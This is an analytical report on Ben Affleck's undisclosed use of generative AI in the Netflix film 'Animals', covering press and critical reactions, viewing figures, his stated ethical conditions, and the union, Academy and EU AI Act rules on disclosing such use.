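The A.V. Club published the most hostile news story. Its writer, Jarrod Jones, complained that the software did work a trained employee might have been paid to do, and that Affleck was "being really cagey about the extent of its use." Most of the article is ridicule. Jones found it unsurprising that Affleck, who had sold an AI company to Netflix, would praise the AI in his own Netflix film. Affleck has played Batman, and the article ends with a 2005 comic in which someone worse takes control of Batman's surveillance AI.

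Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026), a post on a celebrity gossip blog, mainly criticized Affleck's vagueness, accusing him of "playing fast and loose with where exactly he used AI". The post compared the film with *The Brutalist*, whose use of AI had people debating its Oscar chances less than two years earlier. That comparison supports openness less than it seems to, because a specific disclosure can cause trouble too. The row over *The Brutalist* followed from its editor telling an interviewer what the AI was for, including correcting the actors' Hungarian pronunciation.

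GamesRadar+ put Affleck's hesitation in its headline but mostly reported what he said. The writer, Bradley Russell, called AI an "unfortunate buzzword" in Hollywood. He also mentioned a *Resident Evil* artist who had denied using AI, and took the case as a sign that the "witch hunt against creators" isn't always in good faith.

Fortune and Fox News focused more on AI in general than on *Animals*. Fore's article for Fortune led with jobs and challenged Affleck by checking his employment claim against government figures. Wulfsohn's article for Fox News led with Affleck's attack on "propaganda" and his belief that AI will help film-makers. Of the five outlets, only The A.V. Club and Celebitchy complained about the missing details.

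The complaint was fair, but some readers saw only part of Affleck's answer. Celebitchy reproduced Deadline's report from Screentime, which includes what he said after The A.V. Club's quotation ends. That part contains the original English of his remarks about working faster and doing things that would otherwise be out of reach, which Фильм Про had paraphrased.

In the longer quotation, Affleck called *Animals* "a very human movie" and added, "It's not in space, it doesn't have visual effects". He apparently meant that it is a drama about people, without spectacle or conspicuous effects.

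In Deadline's version, the sentence goes directly from "a good example" to "because", with nothing about ethics in between. SlashFilm's *Animals Review* (Evangelista, 2026) quoted it the same way and linked to a video of the interview, so a reporter almost certainly added the bracketed words that The A.V. Club based its headline on.

Some of the irritation predated the film. Mediaweek's *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix* described online criticism that grew as people learned that Affleck had owned an AI company and sold it. The Ankler was among the critics. People who post about a news story aren't a representative sample of the public, so the backlash doesn't show how common the feeling was. But it does make the October reaction harder to interpret, because the A.V. Club, Celebitchy and SlashFilm all mentioned the $587 million sale when they discussed the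 AI in *Animals*, and they may have been reacting to the deal as much as to anything Affleck did in the film.

### What did the reviews say?

Most critics disliked *Animals*, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Tallerico, writing for RogerEbert.com, called it "easily Affleck's worst directorial effort" and thought too many rewrites had drained the script of personality. Jacob Oller gave it a C- in The A.V. Club's *Knock-off kidnapping drama Animals is High And Lowbrow* (2026) and thought the leads were shouting to get the attention of viewers looking at their phones.

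In a Daily Beast review, *Ben Affleck Goes for Broke in Netflix Kidnapping Caper*, Schager (2026) found the story unoriginal and Gillian Anderson's dialogue overwritten, but admired one long, unbroken shot that follows the parents around their house as they learn of the kidnapping. Padilla (2026), in *‘Animals’ Is Ben Affleck at His Most Boring*, also praised a long take but otherwise struggled to stay awake. Padilla considers Affleck one of the best directors working and spent much of the film convinced that somebody else had directed it. Padilla blamed the screenplay, the performances and Affleck's direction, not AI.

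Two smaller sites were much angrier about the technology. Alexander (2026) titled a review for the Belgian site De FilmBlog *Animals van Ben Affleck bewijst dat AI revolutie nog niet voor morgen* ("Ben Affleck's Animals proves the AI revolution won't arrive tomorrow"). Vincent (2026), in *‘Animals’ Movie Review*, opened by calling the embrace of AI in mainstream cinema the most depressing sight the medium has ever seen. Magidson (2026), in *Film Review*, for Awards Radar, had the mildest headline, which called *Animals* "a Dark and Twisty Thriller" without saying whether it was good.

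| Outlet | Critic | Verdict | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RogerEbert.com | Tallerico | Negative | Wonders whether some city shots are AI |
| SlashFilm | Evangelista | Negative | Almost certain that several establishing shots are AI |
| De FilmBlog | Alexander | Negative | Sees "AI slop" in certain scenes and suspects the poster |
| The Cosmic Circus | Vincent | Negative | Condemns AI in mainstream films |
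| The A.V. Club | Oller | C- | Not part of the case against the plot and characters |
| The Daily Beast | Schager | Negative | Not part of the case against the story and camerawork |
| Nexus Point News | Padilla | Negative | Not part of the case against the script and acting |
| Awards Radar | Magidson | "Dark and twisty" | Not in the headline |

All four critics who mentioned AI disliked the film, but so did Oller, Schager and Padilla, for reasons unrelated to AI. Evangelista called *Animals* a disappointment even for someone who can overlook the AI. Eight reviews are too few to show what share of critics cared about it, but they suggest that AI wasn't the main reason for the film's bad reviews.

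### Did any critic find an AI-made shot?

None of these critics identified a specific shot that anyone could check. Evangelista came closest. He wrote that he was "99.9% sure" AI had created several establishing shots of Los Angeles, the brief views that show where a scene takes place, but that he had no confirmation. Tallerico only raised the possibility, and Alexander referred to "certain scenes" without saying which.

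Evangelista and Tallerico both suspected that the film's views of Los Angeles were made with AI. Their reviews appeared within about 15 minutes of each other on the evening of 8 October, so neither is likely to have got the idea from the other's published review. But both critics knew about Affleck's Screentime remarks, and city views are an obvious thing to suspect because they contain no actors and a production can easily get them from elsewhere. Their shared suspicion is slightly better evidence than one critic's would be, but it is still guesswork.

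A skyline can look wrong for ordinary reasons. Films often buy stock footage for such shots, and it may not match the scenes around it. Heavy colour work can also make real buildings look artificial. Schager complained of "multiple mediocre drone shots" and evidently took them for real photography. These may be the shots that Evangelista suspected were computer-generated, but neither review makes that clear.

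Tallerico's reasoning also has a weakness, because it started from how drab the film looks. A critic who looks for AI this way will mostly find shots that look bad, whether or not they used AI, and will miss any AI work that looks good. Only Affleck's own list of the shots that used AI could show how often such suspicions are right.

Alexander was surer, telling readers that they didn't need to know about Affleck's remarks because the "AI slop" was painfully evident. But the review opens with those remarks, so Alexander can't have been judging the film without them. Alexander then linked almost everything about the film to AI, using the term as an insult for anything generic. The review called the plot, which depends on two boys in identical costumes, something ChatGPT would write. It likened Affleck's uncredited borrowing from Kurosawa to what AI does with visual artists' work, and presumed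 that the poster, in which Kerry Washington is barely recognisable, was AI as well. Affleck said he used AI mostly in post-production, however, and Alexander offered no evidence that it wrote any of the script.

Vincent's objection applies whether or not anyone can identify a shot that used AI. If AI is "a technology built on theft", as the review put it, one invisible repair is as objectionable as a whole invented street. How well that description fits the software used on *Animals* depends on its training data.

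Evangelista also said that knowing Affleck had used AI cast a pall over the film, and that he was "constantly wondering how many shots were created with the tech". Affleck had held back the details to protect the illusion, but the general disclosure was enough to damage it for Evangelista. A list of the AI shots might have spared him the guessing, but he probably still would have been unhappy that Affleck had used AI at all.

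### How many people watched?

*Animals* was number one on Netflix in 79 countries by 12 October, three days after its release, according to AlloCiné's *Numéro 1 dans 79 pays* (2026). *Film „Animals“ četiri nedelje na vrhu Netfliksove liste* (2026), on the Serbian site Naslovi.net, gave the film's views for each of its four weeks at the top of Netflix's global list of English-language films. *Animals* was the first film of 2026 to lead that list for four weeks in a row. The daily averages below are those views divided by the number of days.

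| Week | Views | Days on Netflix | Views per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11 October | 23.8 million | 3 | 7.9 million |
| 12 to 18 October | 30.8 million | 7 | 4.4 million |
| 19 to 25 October | 10.7 million | 7 | 1.5 million |
| 26 October to 1 November | 4.7 million | 7 | 0.7 million |

The four weeks add up to 70 million views. Kvorka's *“Animals” i dalje najgledaniji* (2026) gave a three-week total of 65.3 million, which matches the first three rows exactly. Semana's *El thriller de Netflix que arrasó con casi 23 millones de vistas* (2026) put the opening at almost 23 million, which is a little low.

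The film's average daily audience fell by about 45% in the second week. The weekly total still rose, because the first week had only three days, Friday to Sunday.

Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours people spend watching a film by its running time. Kvorka reported 19.3 million hours and 10.7 million views for the third week, which is about 108 minutes a view, roughly the length of *Animals*. Two people who each stop halfway through therefore count as one view, and someone who watches the film twice counts as two. The figures don't show how many people watched the film or how many reached the end.

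The film's four weeks at number one also depended on the competition. In the third week, the runner-up was an animated *Hot Wheels* film with 5.9 million views, and in the fourth, 4.7 million views were enough to keep *Animals* first. Between 16 and 22 November, the top two films on Netflix's chart had 27.6 million and 14.8 million views. *Animals* had enough views in its second week to top that chart, but its fourth-week total was far below the second-placed film's.

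*Animals* was also popular on Samba TV's streaming chart, where it entered at number one, according to TheWrap's *Ben Affleck's New Netflix Thriller Holds Off 'East of Eden,' 'Ted Lasso'* (2026), which the measurement company wrote. It was the third Netflix title in three weeks to lead that chart, and Affleck's *The Rip* had topped it earlier in the year. Affleck's Netflix films were already popular before he said anything about AI in *Animals*.

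We can't tell how the AI news affected the audience, because we don't know how viewers would have reacted if Affleck hadn't discussed AI at Screentime. Some subscribers may have avoided the film because of his remarks, others may have watched out of curiosity, and many probably never heard about them. Kvorka's short report on the third week, for example, covers the figures, plot and cast but doesn't mention AI. Subscribers also pay nothing extra to start a film, so a view is weaker evidence of approval than a cinema ticket.

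### Did viewers like it?

GRYOnline.pl's *Prawie 24 mln wyświetleń w 3 dni*, a Polish report on the opening weekend, described weak reviews and a cool reception from viewers, and credited the film's success to its famous cast. Semana described opinions as divided. Both are journalists' summaries, and neither reports how many viewers disliked the film or whether the use of AI affected their opinions.

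Audience scores would be only a little more informative, because viewers choose whether to rate a film and a low score doesn't show why they disliked it. Someone who gives *Animals* one star might be protesting against AI or might agree with Padilla that the film is boring. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask viewers whether they had heard about the AI before they watched, then compare the two groups' opinions. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since people who follow film news may be harder to please.

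### Cast, crew and unions

The A.V. Club, GamesRadar+ and Celebitchy quoted only Affleck on the AI in *Animals* in their early coverage. They didn't quote any editors, effects artists, unions or other actors, although the people who finished the film could settle most of the critics' suspicions. None of the three described an organised protest, but they all published before the release, so their articles can't show how the film industry reacted once the film was out. Silence from the crew wouldn't necessarily mean approval, because productions commonly ask crew members to sign confidentiality agreements.

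Affleck's release-day interviews with TheWrap and GQ weren't a reply to the reviews. Netflix updated its page for the film the day after Tallerico and Evangelista raised suspicions about the city shots, but the update didn't address those suspicions.

Tallerico compared *Animals* with *Nightcrawler* and *Inherent Vice*, two admired Los Angeles films that Robert Elswit shot, and thought it looked much worse. Elswit may be taking the blame for dull views of the city that software made. If he shot them himself, critics are publicly questioning whether his own work was computer-generated.

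## Does the use meet Affleck's own test of ethical AI?

Affleck set out his standards for AI mainly in his Hollywood Reporter interview and in the statement he wrote for Netflix's announcement in March. They amount to four conditions: the software must not be trained on other people's copyrighted work, nobody may appear in a film without permission and payment, the tools must not replace people, and artists must keep the creative decisions. Nobody outside the production can yet say whether *Animals* meets them, mainly because Affleck hasn't named the software.

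It also isn't clear that Affleck meant the rules as a test of this film. AsiaOne presented them as his plan for the future, while The News International's *Ben Affleck on where he drew the line with AI use* (2026) said he had set strict rules for the AI in *Animals*. Both relied on the same interview. The second article is a little careless. It says he rejects tools "built by someone he looks up to", which is almost certainly a garbled version of his objection to tools that learn from his peers' work. Still, it would be odd for a director to announce these rules a week before releasing a film that broke them.

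Affleck has used the word "ethical" himself. In The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026), he recalls telling Matt Damon that they should make as many films as they could because "we're finished". According to the article, he then began working on how to use AI "in an ethical way". He was apparently talking about developing his tools, so the phrase applies only indirectly to *Animals*.

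### What did the software learn from?

Affleck's rule on training data covers everything a model has learned, no matter who trained it or when. AsiaOne quotes him as saying he wouldn't use something that "trains on or has learned from" such work.

TheWrap reported that InterPositive said it had built its own model from footage it shot itself, without public assets or copy-protected material. But Affleck told GQ's podcast that he used his footage for the last stage of training on openly available models. If so, others had already trained those models on other data, and InterPositive's assurance may not account for it.

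Further training of this kind, called fine-tuning, might train a model to reproduce how a particular lens behaves, but the model's ability to depict streets, faces and water still comes mostly from the video its original developer used. An "open" model is one that other people may download, whether or not its developer had permission to use the training video. Many developers don't say where their video came from.

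| Stage of training | Likely material | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | Not known | The model's developer |
| InterPositive's fine-tuning | Its own soundstage footage, perhaps with computer-made examples | InterPositive and Netflix |
| Adaptation to one film | That film's dailies | The production |

InterPositive's assurance applies to its own fine-tuning and the adaptation to each film. It would apply to the whole model only if the developer of the open model it fine-tuned had also avoided copyrighted work, or if InterPositive had later trained a replacement from scratch.

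The second possibility is unlikely because the company probably had little footage. If five cameras each recorded four hours every working day of Affleck's eight-month shoot, that would be roughly 3,500 hours, or 21 weeks of continuous video, all from a soundstage. General video models usually learn from far more footage and much more varied scenes. In Netflix's announcement, Affleck called his datasets "deliberately smaller", which suits fine-tuning much better than training a model from scratch. InterPositive's chief creative technologist, Joe Penna, had worked at Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion, so the team had someone who knew open models well, though this doesn't show which one it used.

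*Bespoke AI models are the next big thing in filmmaking* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026) reported that Asteria, another AI film studio, calls its base model "ethical" because it licensed the material in the core dataset. This is a clearer claim about the first stage of training, where InterPositive's position is least clear.

The patent records don't help much in establishing whether anyone outside InterPositive has examined its data. The captioned clips in the patent that Follows examined could be InterPositive's own footage or somebody else's. The examiner in the Prosecution Insights records considered whether the training method was new and not obvious, which doesn't depend on whether the applicant had the rights to its clips. Netflix presumably asked about those rights before it bought the company, since it could inherit any lawsuit. However, its announcement cites no outside audit, and in March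 it turned down interview requests from TheWrap and The Verge.

According to Beverly Boy Productions, the filings describe a consumer app with filters such as "Classic 70's mob movie". This app would be difficult to develop under Affleck's rule. InterPositive could teach a model that look by shooting new footage with old lenses and period lighting, but it would be much easier to use the famous films themselves, which are copyrighted and the work of Affleck's peers. The app was planned for home videos and isn't evidence about *Animals*.

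Even if InterPositive met Affleck's test, *Animals* could still fail it. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* reported that InterPositive's model would work with tools from Netflix's outside partners. If an effects company relit one scene of *Animals* with a program trained on films taken from the internet, the film would break Affleck's rule, no matter how carefully he had shot his own dataset.

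### Did everyone agree, and did they get paid?

Affleck wants AI to reach Hollywood through companies that sign agreements with the guilds and don't put people in films without permission and payment. This is a standard for companies, and he hasn't said how he applied it to the people in *Animals*. Union contracts probably gave the main cast some protection.

The performers in InterPositive's training footage matter too. The newsletter FutureParty quotes a Deadline report that "human actors on a secure soundstage" created the data. Presumably they were paid and knew they were being filmed. It's less clear whether they knew they were training a commercial AI product, because the company was secret at the time. Their release forms would show whether they did.

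If the production adapted a model to its dailies, it also trained the software on the faces of Kerry Washington, Steven Yeun and the rest of the cast. In The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck downplays AI fears in Hollywood*, Affleck argued that the law already protects a person's name, image and likeness. But performers can only object to uses they know about. An actor who sees a three-second shot of himself listening may not remember whether he ever gave that reaction, so he depends on the production to tell him.

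Invented people are a harder case. Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix*, which draws on Deadline's reading of a 2024 patent application by Affleck, reports that he projected a 70% saving on background actors and stand-ins. If software filled a campaign rally with invented people, there would be no one to ask or pay, so the crowd would meet Affleck's condition on permission, but extras would still lose a day's work. It would also contradict his October assurance that the tools aren't for making fake people. There is no evidence that *Animals* contains such a crowd.

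### Do films that use AI employ as many people?

At Screentime, Affleck said that films using AI have the same number of people, or even more. According to Fore, he also said he hadn't seen anyone use it just to "smash costs or do heinous things". Fore contrasted this with Labor Department figures showing that American film and video production lost 49,000 jobs, or 21%, between 2016 and 2026, which implies a fall from about 233,000 jobs to about 184,000.

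The total number of jobs in an industry depends on how many productions there are and how many people each one employs. For example, if an industry makes 100 films with 200 people each, it has 20,000 jobs. If ten years later it makes 70 films with 220 people each, the total has fallen by 23% to 15,400, even though each film employs 10% more people. If it instead makes 150 films with 160 people each, the total has risen by 20% to 24,000, even though each film employs 20% fewer people.

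Affleck could therefore be right about the films he had in mind despite the real decline, and growth wouldn't have proved him right. The decade also included a pandemic, the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 and cutbacks by streaming services. The figures cover only American jobs, so they leave out effects artists in other countries who work on American films.

Affleck's claim is difficult to test because the remarks that Fore quotes don't name a film. Even if they did, counting the people in the credits wouldn't be enough. If 50 effects artists each spend ten weeks on a film, they do 500 weeks of work. If 60 people using AI each spend four weeks on it, they do 240. The second film employs more people, as Affleck says, but provides less than half as much work. Some of the 60 may also be software engineers, so the new jobs may not go to the artists who used to trace figures by hand.

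Affleck was much blunter about this before anyone knew he owned an AI company. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," he said at a CNBC conference in November 2024. In The A.V. Club's longer version of the quotation, he said AI would "hammer that space". He also said that maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something. That month, Berger (2024), in *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’*, reported his view that AI lacks the taste to replace them. These opinions are consistent if the irreplaceable people are writers, directors and actors. They are very hard to reconcile with his October 2026 statement that the tools are not about replacing "anybody, ever".

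Affleck may have changed his mind in two years, or he may have meant only that nobody should use the tools with the aim of replacing people. If he meant that, the promise would be nearly useless to an effects artist, because the artist loses the same job whatever the director intended.

IATSE, the main union for film crews, hasn't taken a position on the Netflix deal. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) reported that the union, which represents camera operators, lighting technicians and other crew members, said it doesn't comment on mergers and acquisitions. Affleck had joined hundreds of people in the business in signing on to the Creators Coalition on AI, which calls for "responsible, human-centered innovation", but that statement is too general to commit him to keeping any particular job.

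### Cheaper films or better ones?

The 2024 application is much more specific about money than Affleck has been in public. It deals with costs "below the line", the film industry's term for spending on everything except the writers, directors, producers and actors with speaking parts. Moneywise gives these projections from Deadline's report:

| Department | Projected saving |
|---|---|
| Background actors and stand-ins | 70% |
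| Visual effects | About 50% |
| Set dressing | 40% |
| Additional units away from the main location | 40% |
| Art department | 30% |
| All below-the-line costs | At least 10% to 20% |

In the application's example, InterPositive cuts $7 million from a $32.1 million below-the-line budget, or about 22%. Beverly Boy Productions describes the 10% to 20% figure as a share of total production costs, but Deadline, the better source, applied it only to below-the-line spending.

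These figures show what Affleck was offering customers in 2024. They are poor evidence of what the tools save, because applicants want their inventions to look valuable and patent examiners don't test the claimed savings. The application also suggests that AI companies could charge "a fraction of the cost savings as their fee". Under that arrangement, InterPositive would have earned more whenever a production spent less on its crew. Netflix now owns the tools, so it can keep all of the savings.

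Moneywise also reports that InterPositive's original backer was RedBird Capital Partners, the firm of Artists Equity co-founder Gerry Cardinale. So Affleck wasn't the only person with ties to both the film and the AI company.

Netflix says it wants better work. "For me, it's not really about cheaper, it's really about better," its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, told Affleck on camera. That was probably in the conversation Netflix released in March, before Deadline's report on the application, so she probably wasn't responding to the figures. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, had said in 2025 that AI could make films and series "better, not just cheaper", which allows for both. This July, Netflix described its use of generative AI on around 300 titles and gave lower cost as one of its aims. Netflix very likely wants films to be both better and cheaper, as most studios do.

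Affleck argues that viewers will get more episodes of their favourite shows and "more human work". He could be right. If an effects shot costs half as much and directors order twice as many, spending on effects stays the same. But the application counted the $7 million as a saving, and a studio can't save that money if it spends it on extra shots.

Affleck seems to have spent at least some of the gain on *Animals* itself, since he said AI let him do things he otherwise couldn't have done. To find out how much, we would need to compare the final accounts with the budget from before he decided to use AI.

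### Who made the creative decisions?

This is the easiest condition for Affleck to meet, at least in his own case. He directed the film and says he got no notes from Netflix, so it seems very unlikely that anyone forced AI on him.

If Affleck used software to relight a scene that Robert Elswit had lit, an artist made the decision, but it changed a colleague's work. Directors have always been able to overrule their cinematographers, and colourists have long altered images after a shoot. Relighting software lets a director change the lighting much more without the cinematographer in the room.

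The patent application promised to leave intact the "creative vision and direction of human filmmakers". The A.V. Club argued that when Affleck talks about protecting creators, he seems to mean only the jobs he has held himself, and that a production loses many human judgments with every skilled worker it cuts. That is a fair criticism of the application, which protects directors in principle while projecting large savings on the art department. In March, Bajaria went further than Affleck, saying that new tools shouldn't replace the work of "writers, directors, actors, and crews".

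Elswit and the editors, William Goldenberg and Christopher Rouse, know whether they chose the AI changes to *Animals*, approved them or found out later. David Fincher could discuss the tools in general, since he has used them on a forthcoming film with Brad Pitt, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Moneywise. But he is making that film for Netflix, which owns the tools, so he isn't neutral either.

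### What could Affleck prove without naming a shot?

Affleck could let outsiders check most of his conditions and still keep every AI-assisted shot secret.

| Condition | Evidence that would test it | What viewers would learn about the shots |
|---|---|---|
| No copyrighted training data | The name of each AI tool and the model beneath it, with an audit of the data | Nothing |
| Permission and payment | A statement that the film has no digital replicas, or that everyone copied agreed and got paid, with confirmation from the performers | At most, that replicas exist |
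| No replacement of people | Weeks of work in each department, next to the plan from before the AI work | Nothing about individual shots |
| Decisions left to artists | Accounts from the cinematographer, editors and effects artists | Little, unless they give examples |

The training data would be the simplest place to start. Directors routinely say which camera they used, and naming the AI software would likewise not count as specific disclosure, because it doesn't identify a shot, a sound or a task. An auditor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result. If the open model's developer won't say what the model was trained on, Affleck couldn't show that he had kept his rule, but viewers would at least know why.

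On likeness, Affleck would lose almost nothing by saying the film has no digital replicas, if that is true. If it has some, disclosing that might prompt viewers to look for them, though he wouldn't have to say which actor or scene.

The employment figures would be less conclusive, since nobody made a version of *Animals* without AI to compare them with. The best substitute would be to compare them with an early budget and schedule. This would show, for example, whether the production had planned to hire 200 extras for a rally and then hired 40.

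Creative control is the only condition that would be hard to verify this way. A cinematographer who hopes to work with Affleck again is unlikely to complain about him in public, so a signed statement that everyone was happy wouldn't prove much. The most convincing evidence would be a shot before and after the AI work, with an account of who asked for each change, but providing it would require revealing the shot.

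## Did any rule or custom require him to say more?

No rule seems to have required Affleck to tell the public which shots in *Animals* used AI. Most rules on AI in films require a production to tell the studio, the performers, the director or a union, and none of them has to pass the information on. The main exception is an EU law that took effect about ten weeks before the film came out. It may require a notice to viewers that a film contains certain AI-made images, but it doesn't require a list of them.

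The table shows how the current rules apply to three hypothetical changes that most viewers wouldn't notice: removing a camera operator's reflection from a shop window, generating the missing close-up of Tom listening, and inventing a view of Los Angeles that no camera recorded.

| Does the production have to tell... | Reflection removed | Close-up of Tom | Invented city view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix? | Yes, and get written approval | Yes, and get written approval | Yes, and get written approval |
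| The actor? | No | Depends on the script and what he performed | No |
| The director? | Yes, if it affects a creative element | Yes | Yes |
| The Academy? | Only if it asks | Only if it asks | Only if it asks |
| Viewers in the EU? | Probably not | Possibly, in general terms | Possibly, in general terms |
| Viewers in the US? | No | No | No |

### What did Netflix need to know?

Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025, about four months after *Animals* finished shooting. TV Tech's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes the guidance. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any generative AI they intend to use, and for most low-risk uses that may be enough. They need written approval first if the output includes a performer's likeness, personal data, someone else's intellectual property, or material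 that goes into the finished film ("final deliverables").

A production that uses AI to remove a reflection from a window needs written approval because the change is part of the finished film, even though no viewer will notice it. If it uses AI only for a rough sketch of the scene and then discards the sketch, talking to Netflix may be enough.

The guidance also poses a problem for software like InterPositive's, because InterPositive's method involves training a model on a film's dailies. One condition is that the tools don't "store, reuse, or train on production data inputs or outputs". Partners also need explicit approval to put unreleased Netflix footage into AI tools. A production that can't meet these conditions isn't banned outright from using the tools, but it has to go back to Netflix before it proceeds.

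If Affleck used InterPositive on *Animals* between August 2025 and the sale in March 2026, and followed the guidance, somebody at Netflix would have approved the use of his little-known company's software months before Netflix bought the company. We don't know that this happened. But if the production used any generative AI in the finished film after August 2025, Netflix should have a record of what it approved, and that record may be close to the list that Affleck didn't give the Screentime audience.

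The record may be incomplete. Affleck had several months of post-production before Netflix published the guidance, and his contract with Netflix isn't public. Copyright litigator Mark Lezama said in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that the guidance would work only if partners complied with it.

The guidance says, "Audiences should be able to trust what they see and hear on screen," and warns against material that people could mistake for real events, such as a fake news report with a real journalist. But the passages TV Tech quotes only tell partners to avoid misleading people, not to put a notice on the film.

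### Did the cast have a right to know?

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has the most detailed AI rules of the three unions that agreed new contracts with the studios in 2026. *Animals* was shot under the union's previous contract, which ran from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, 2023). The new contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The old one probably governed most of the work on *Animals*, though some post-production may have continued after it expired.

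Both contracts let a producer use a digital replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, within limits. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the alteration can't go beyond how the original work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the new contract, the actor must also have received the script by the last day he performed the scene.

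In the kitchen scene, the script might have said that Tom listens in silence, as he did in the wide shot. The producer could argue that a close-up of the same silence is consistent with both the script and his performance. If the director decides during editing that Tom should smile, the producer can't write the smile into a new script to avoid asking for his consent. It is less clear whether a shot nobody filmed counts as an alteration at all. Tom's agent could reasonably say that it is a new performance and needs new consent.

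The 2026 contract also covers replicas made without a scan. Producers can now build one from footage shot for the film, and the contract makes clear that the actor has the same protections as if he had been scanned. InterPositive does something very similar with dailies, so a studio using such a tool today couldn't argue that the rules don't apply because it never scanned anyone.

The contract has separate terms for invented people. It defines a "Synthetic" as an AI-made character that gives the clear impression of being a real performer but isn't recognisable as any particular one. A producer who wants to use a Synthetic has to notify the union and bargain over it. The 2023 contract already required this. The new one adds a fixed timetable, and producers now agree that they don't intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". One invented campaign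 worker standing next to Mark Kimball would probably require notice, but a blur of faces at the back of a rally might not, because it may not give a clear impression of any particular performer.

The contract also requires notice to the union when a producer licenses performances to train AI, but this probably wouldn't cover InterPositive. The rule applies when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the AI is commercially available to the public. Netflix owns InterPositive and has said it doesn't plan to sell the tools. So Netflix could train them on its own productions without giving this notice, though the rules on replicas would still apply.

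### What about the writers, the director and the crew?

The Writers Guild of America's rules have little to do with post-production. Under its contract, a company must tell a writer if any material it gives them was generated by AI, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The guild won that rule in 2023 and kept it in the current contract, which began on 2 May 2026. The rule would have applied if Netflix had given Affleck, McIntyre and Ray an AI-written outline, but relighting a scene they had already written doesn't give them any new written material.

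An employer can't use generative AI on the creative elements of a picture without consulting the director, according to *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a summary by the Directors Guild of America (DGA). The summary is for directors of television episodes, who work under the same Basic Agreement as film directors. The 2026 contract, which members ratified in June, also gives directors control over AI-generated footage, according to the guild's account of the deal (DGA, 2026).

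Applied to *Animals*, the duty to consult is almost comical. Affleck's own studio produced the film, so it would have had to consult Affleck.

*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison of the three deals by the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes the directors' contract as adding "transparency obligations" on the use of generative AI. These obligations are between employers and the guild or its members. They give directors more information and control, but they don't require a director to tell anyone else about using AI.

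None of the three contracts covers Robert Elswit's cinematography or the two editors' work, which come under separate IATSE contracts. Many of the effects artists who do this kind of repair have no union, although they are more likely than the actors to know which shots used AI.

### Could the Academy have asked?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, doesn't require every film to declare its use of AI. It set out its approach in April 2025, announcing that generative AI and other digital tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. The change, reported by the trade outlet IBC, followed an awards season with rows over AI in *The Brutalist* and other films.

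On 1 May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences added a rule that lets it ask for more information about how a film used AI and who authored the work (*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars*, 2026). It may ask "if questions arise" (Advanced Television, 2026). The new rules also limit the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and require screenplays to have human authors.

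Affleck's remarks at Screentime would give the Academy a reason to ask. But it can ask only if Netflix entered *Animals*, which depends partly on whether the film's limited cinema release met the Academy's requirements. The final deadline for the general categories was 12 November, five weeks after the film opened. If the Academy did ask, the new rule wouldn't require it to publish the answer.

Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, pointed out that the Academy hasn't banned AI and relies on its members to decide whether humans directed the creative work. But a member considering Elswit for the cinematography award would need to know whether he lit a scene or software relit it. With only Affleck's general disclosure, the member would have to guess, as the critics did.

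The visual effects category requires more disclosure. Academy members must watch "before and after" reels from the shortlisted films, which show the original footage and then the finished shot, before they can vote in the final round. Any shortlisted film therefore has to reveal some of its work to thousands of people in the film industry.

### Does EU law require a notice to viewers?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving viewers a right to know. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake broadly, as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Act can apply to an American company if people in the EU see the result.

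The duty began on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in July delayed other parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties went ahead, except that older systems that generate content got until 2 December to add marks that software can read. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirmed in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this extra time didn't apply to the disclosure of deep fakes.

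The Act is less strict when a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, such as a film. It only requires disclosure that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of the work. A notice saying "This film contains images made with AI" might be enough, and nobody would have to identify the shots.

A scene in a thriller can be a deep fake even though everybody knows the story is invented, since otherwise the Act wouldn't need this special rule for fictional works. The view of Los Angeles is probably the best example, because the city exists and viewers would normally assume that a camera had recorded it. The close-up of Tom resembles an existing person, the actor. The shop window is a much weaker case, since the street looks as it did on the night, except that the camera operator is missing.

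The meaning of "deep fake" in the EU AI Act is already in dispute, and a court may eventually have to decide it. The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and the European Advertising Standards Alliance complained that they extended the term beyond the Act's wording, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. The alliance represents the advertising industry's own regulators, so it has an interest in a narrow definition.

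*Animals* came out too late to qualify for the rule's exemption for older content. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a notice added later, but Netflix released the film on 9 October. The production had probably finished much of the AI work by August, and a lawyer might argue that this date should count instead. That argument looks weak because the exemption, as Cobalt describes it, depends on when the content was in circulation.

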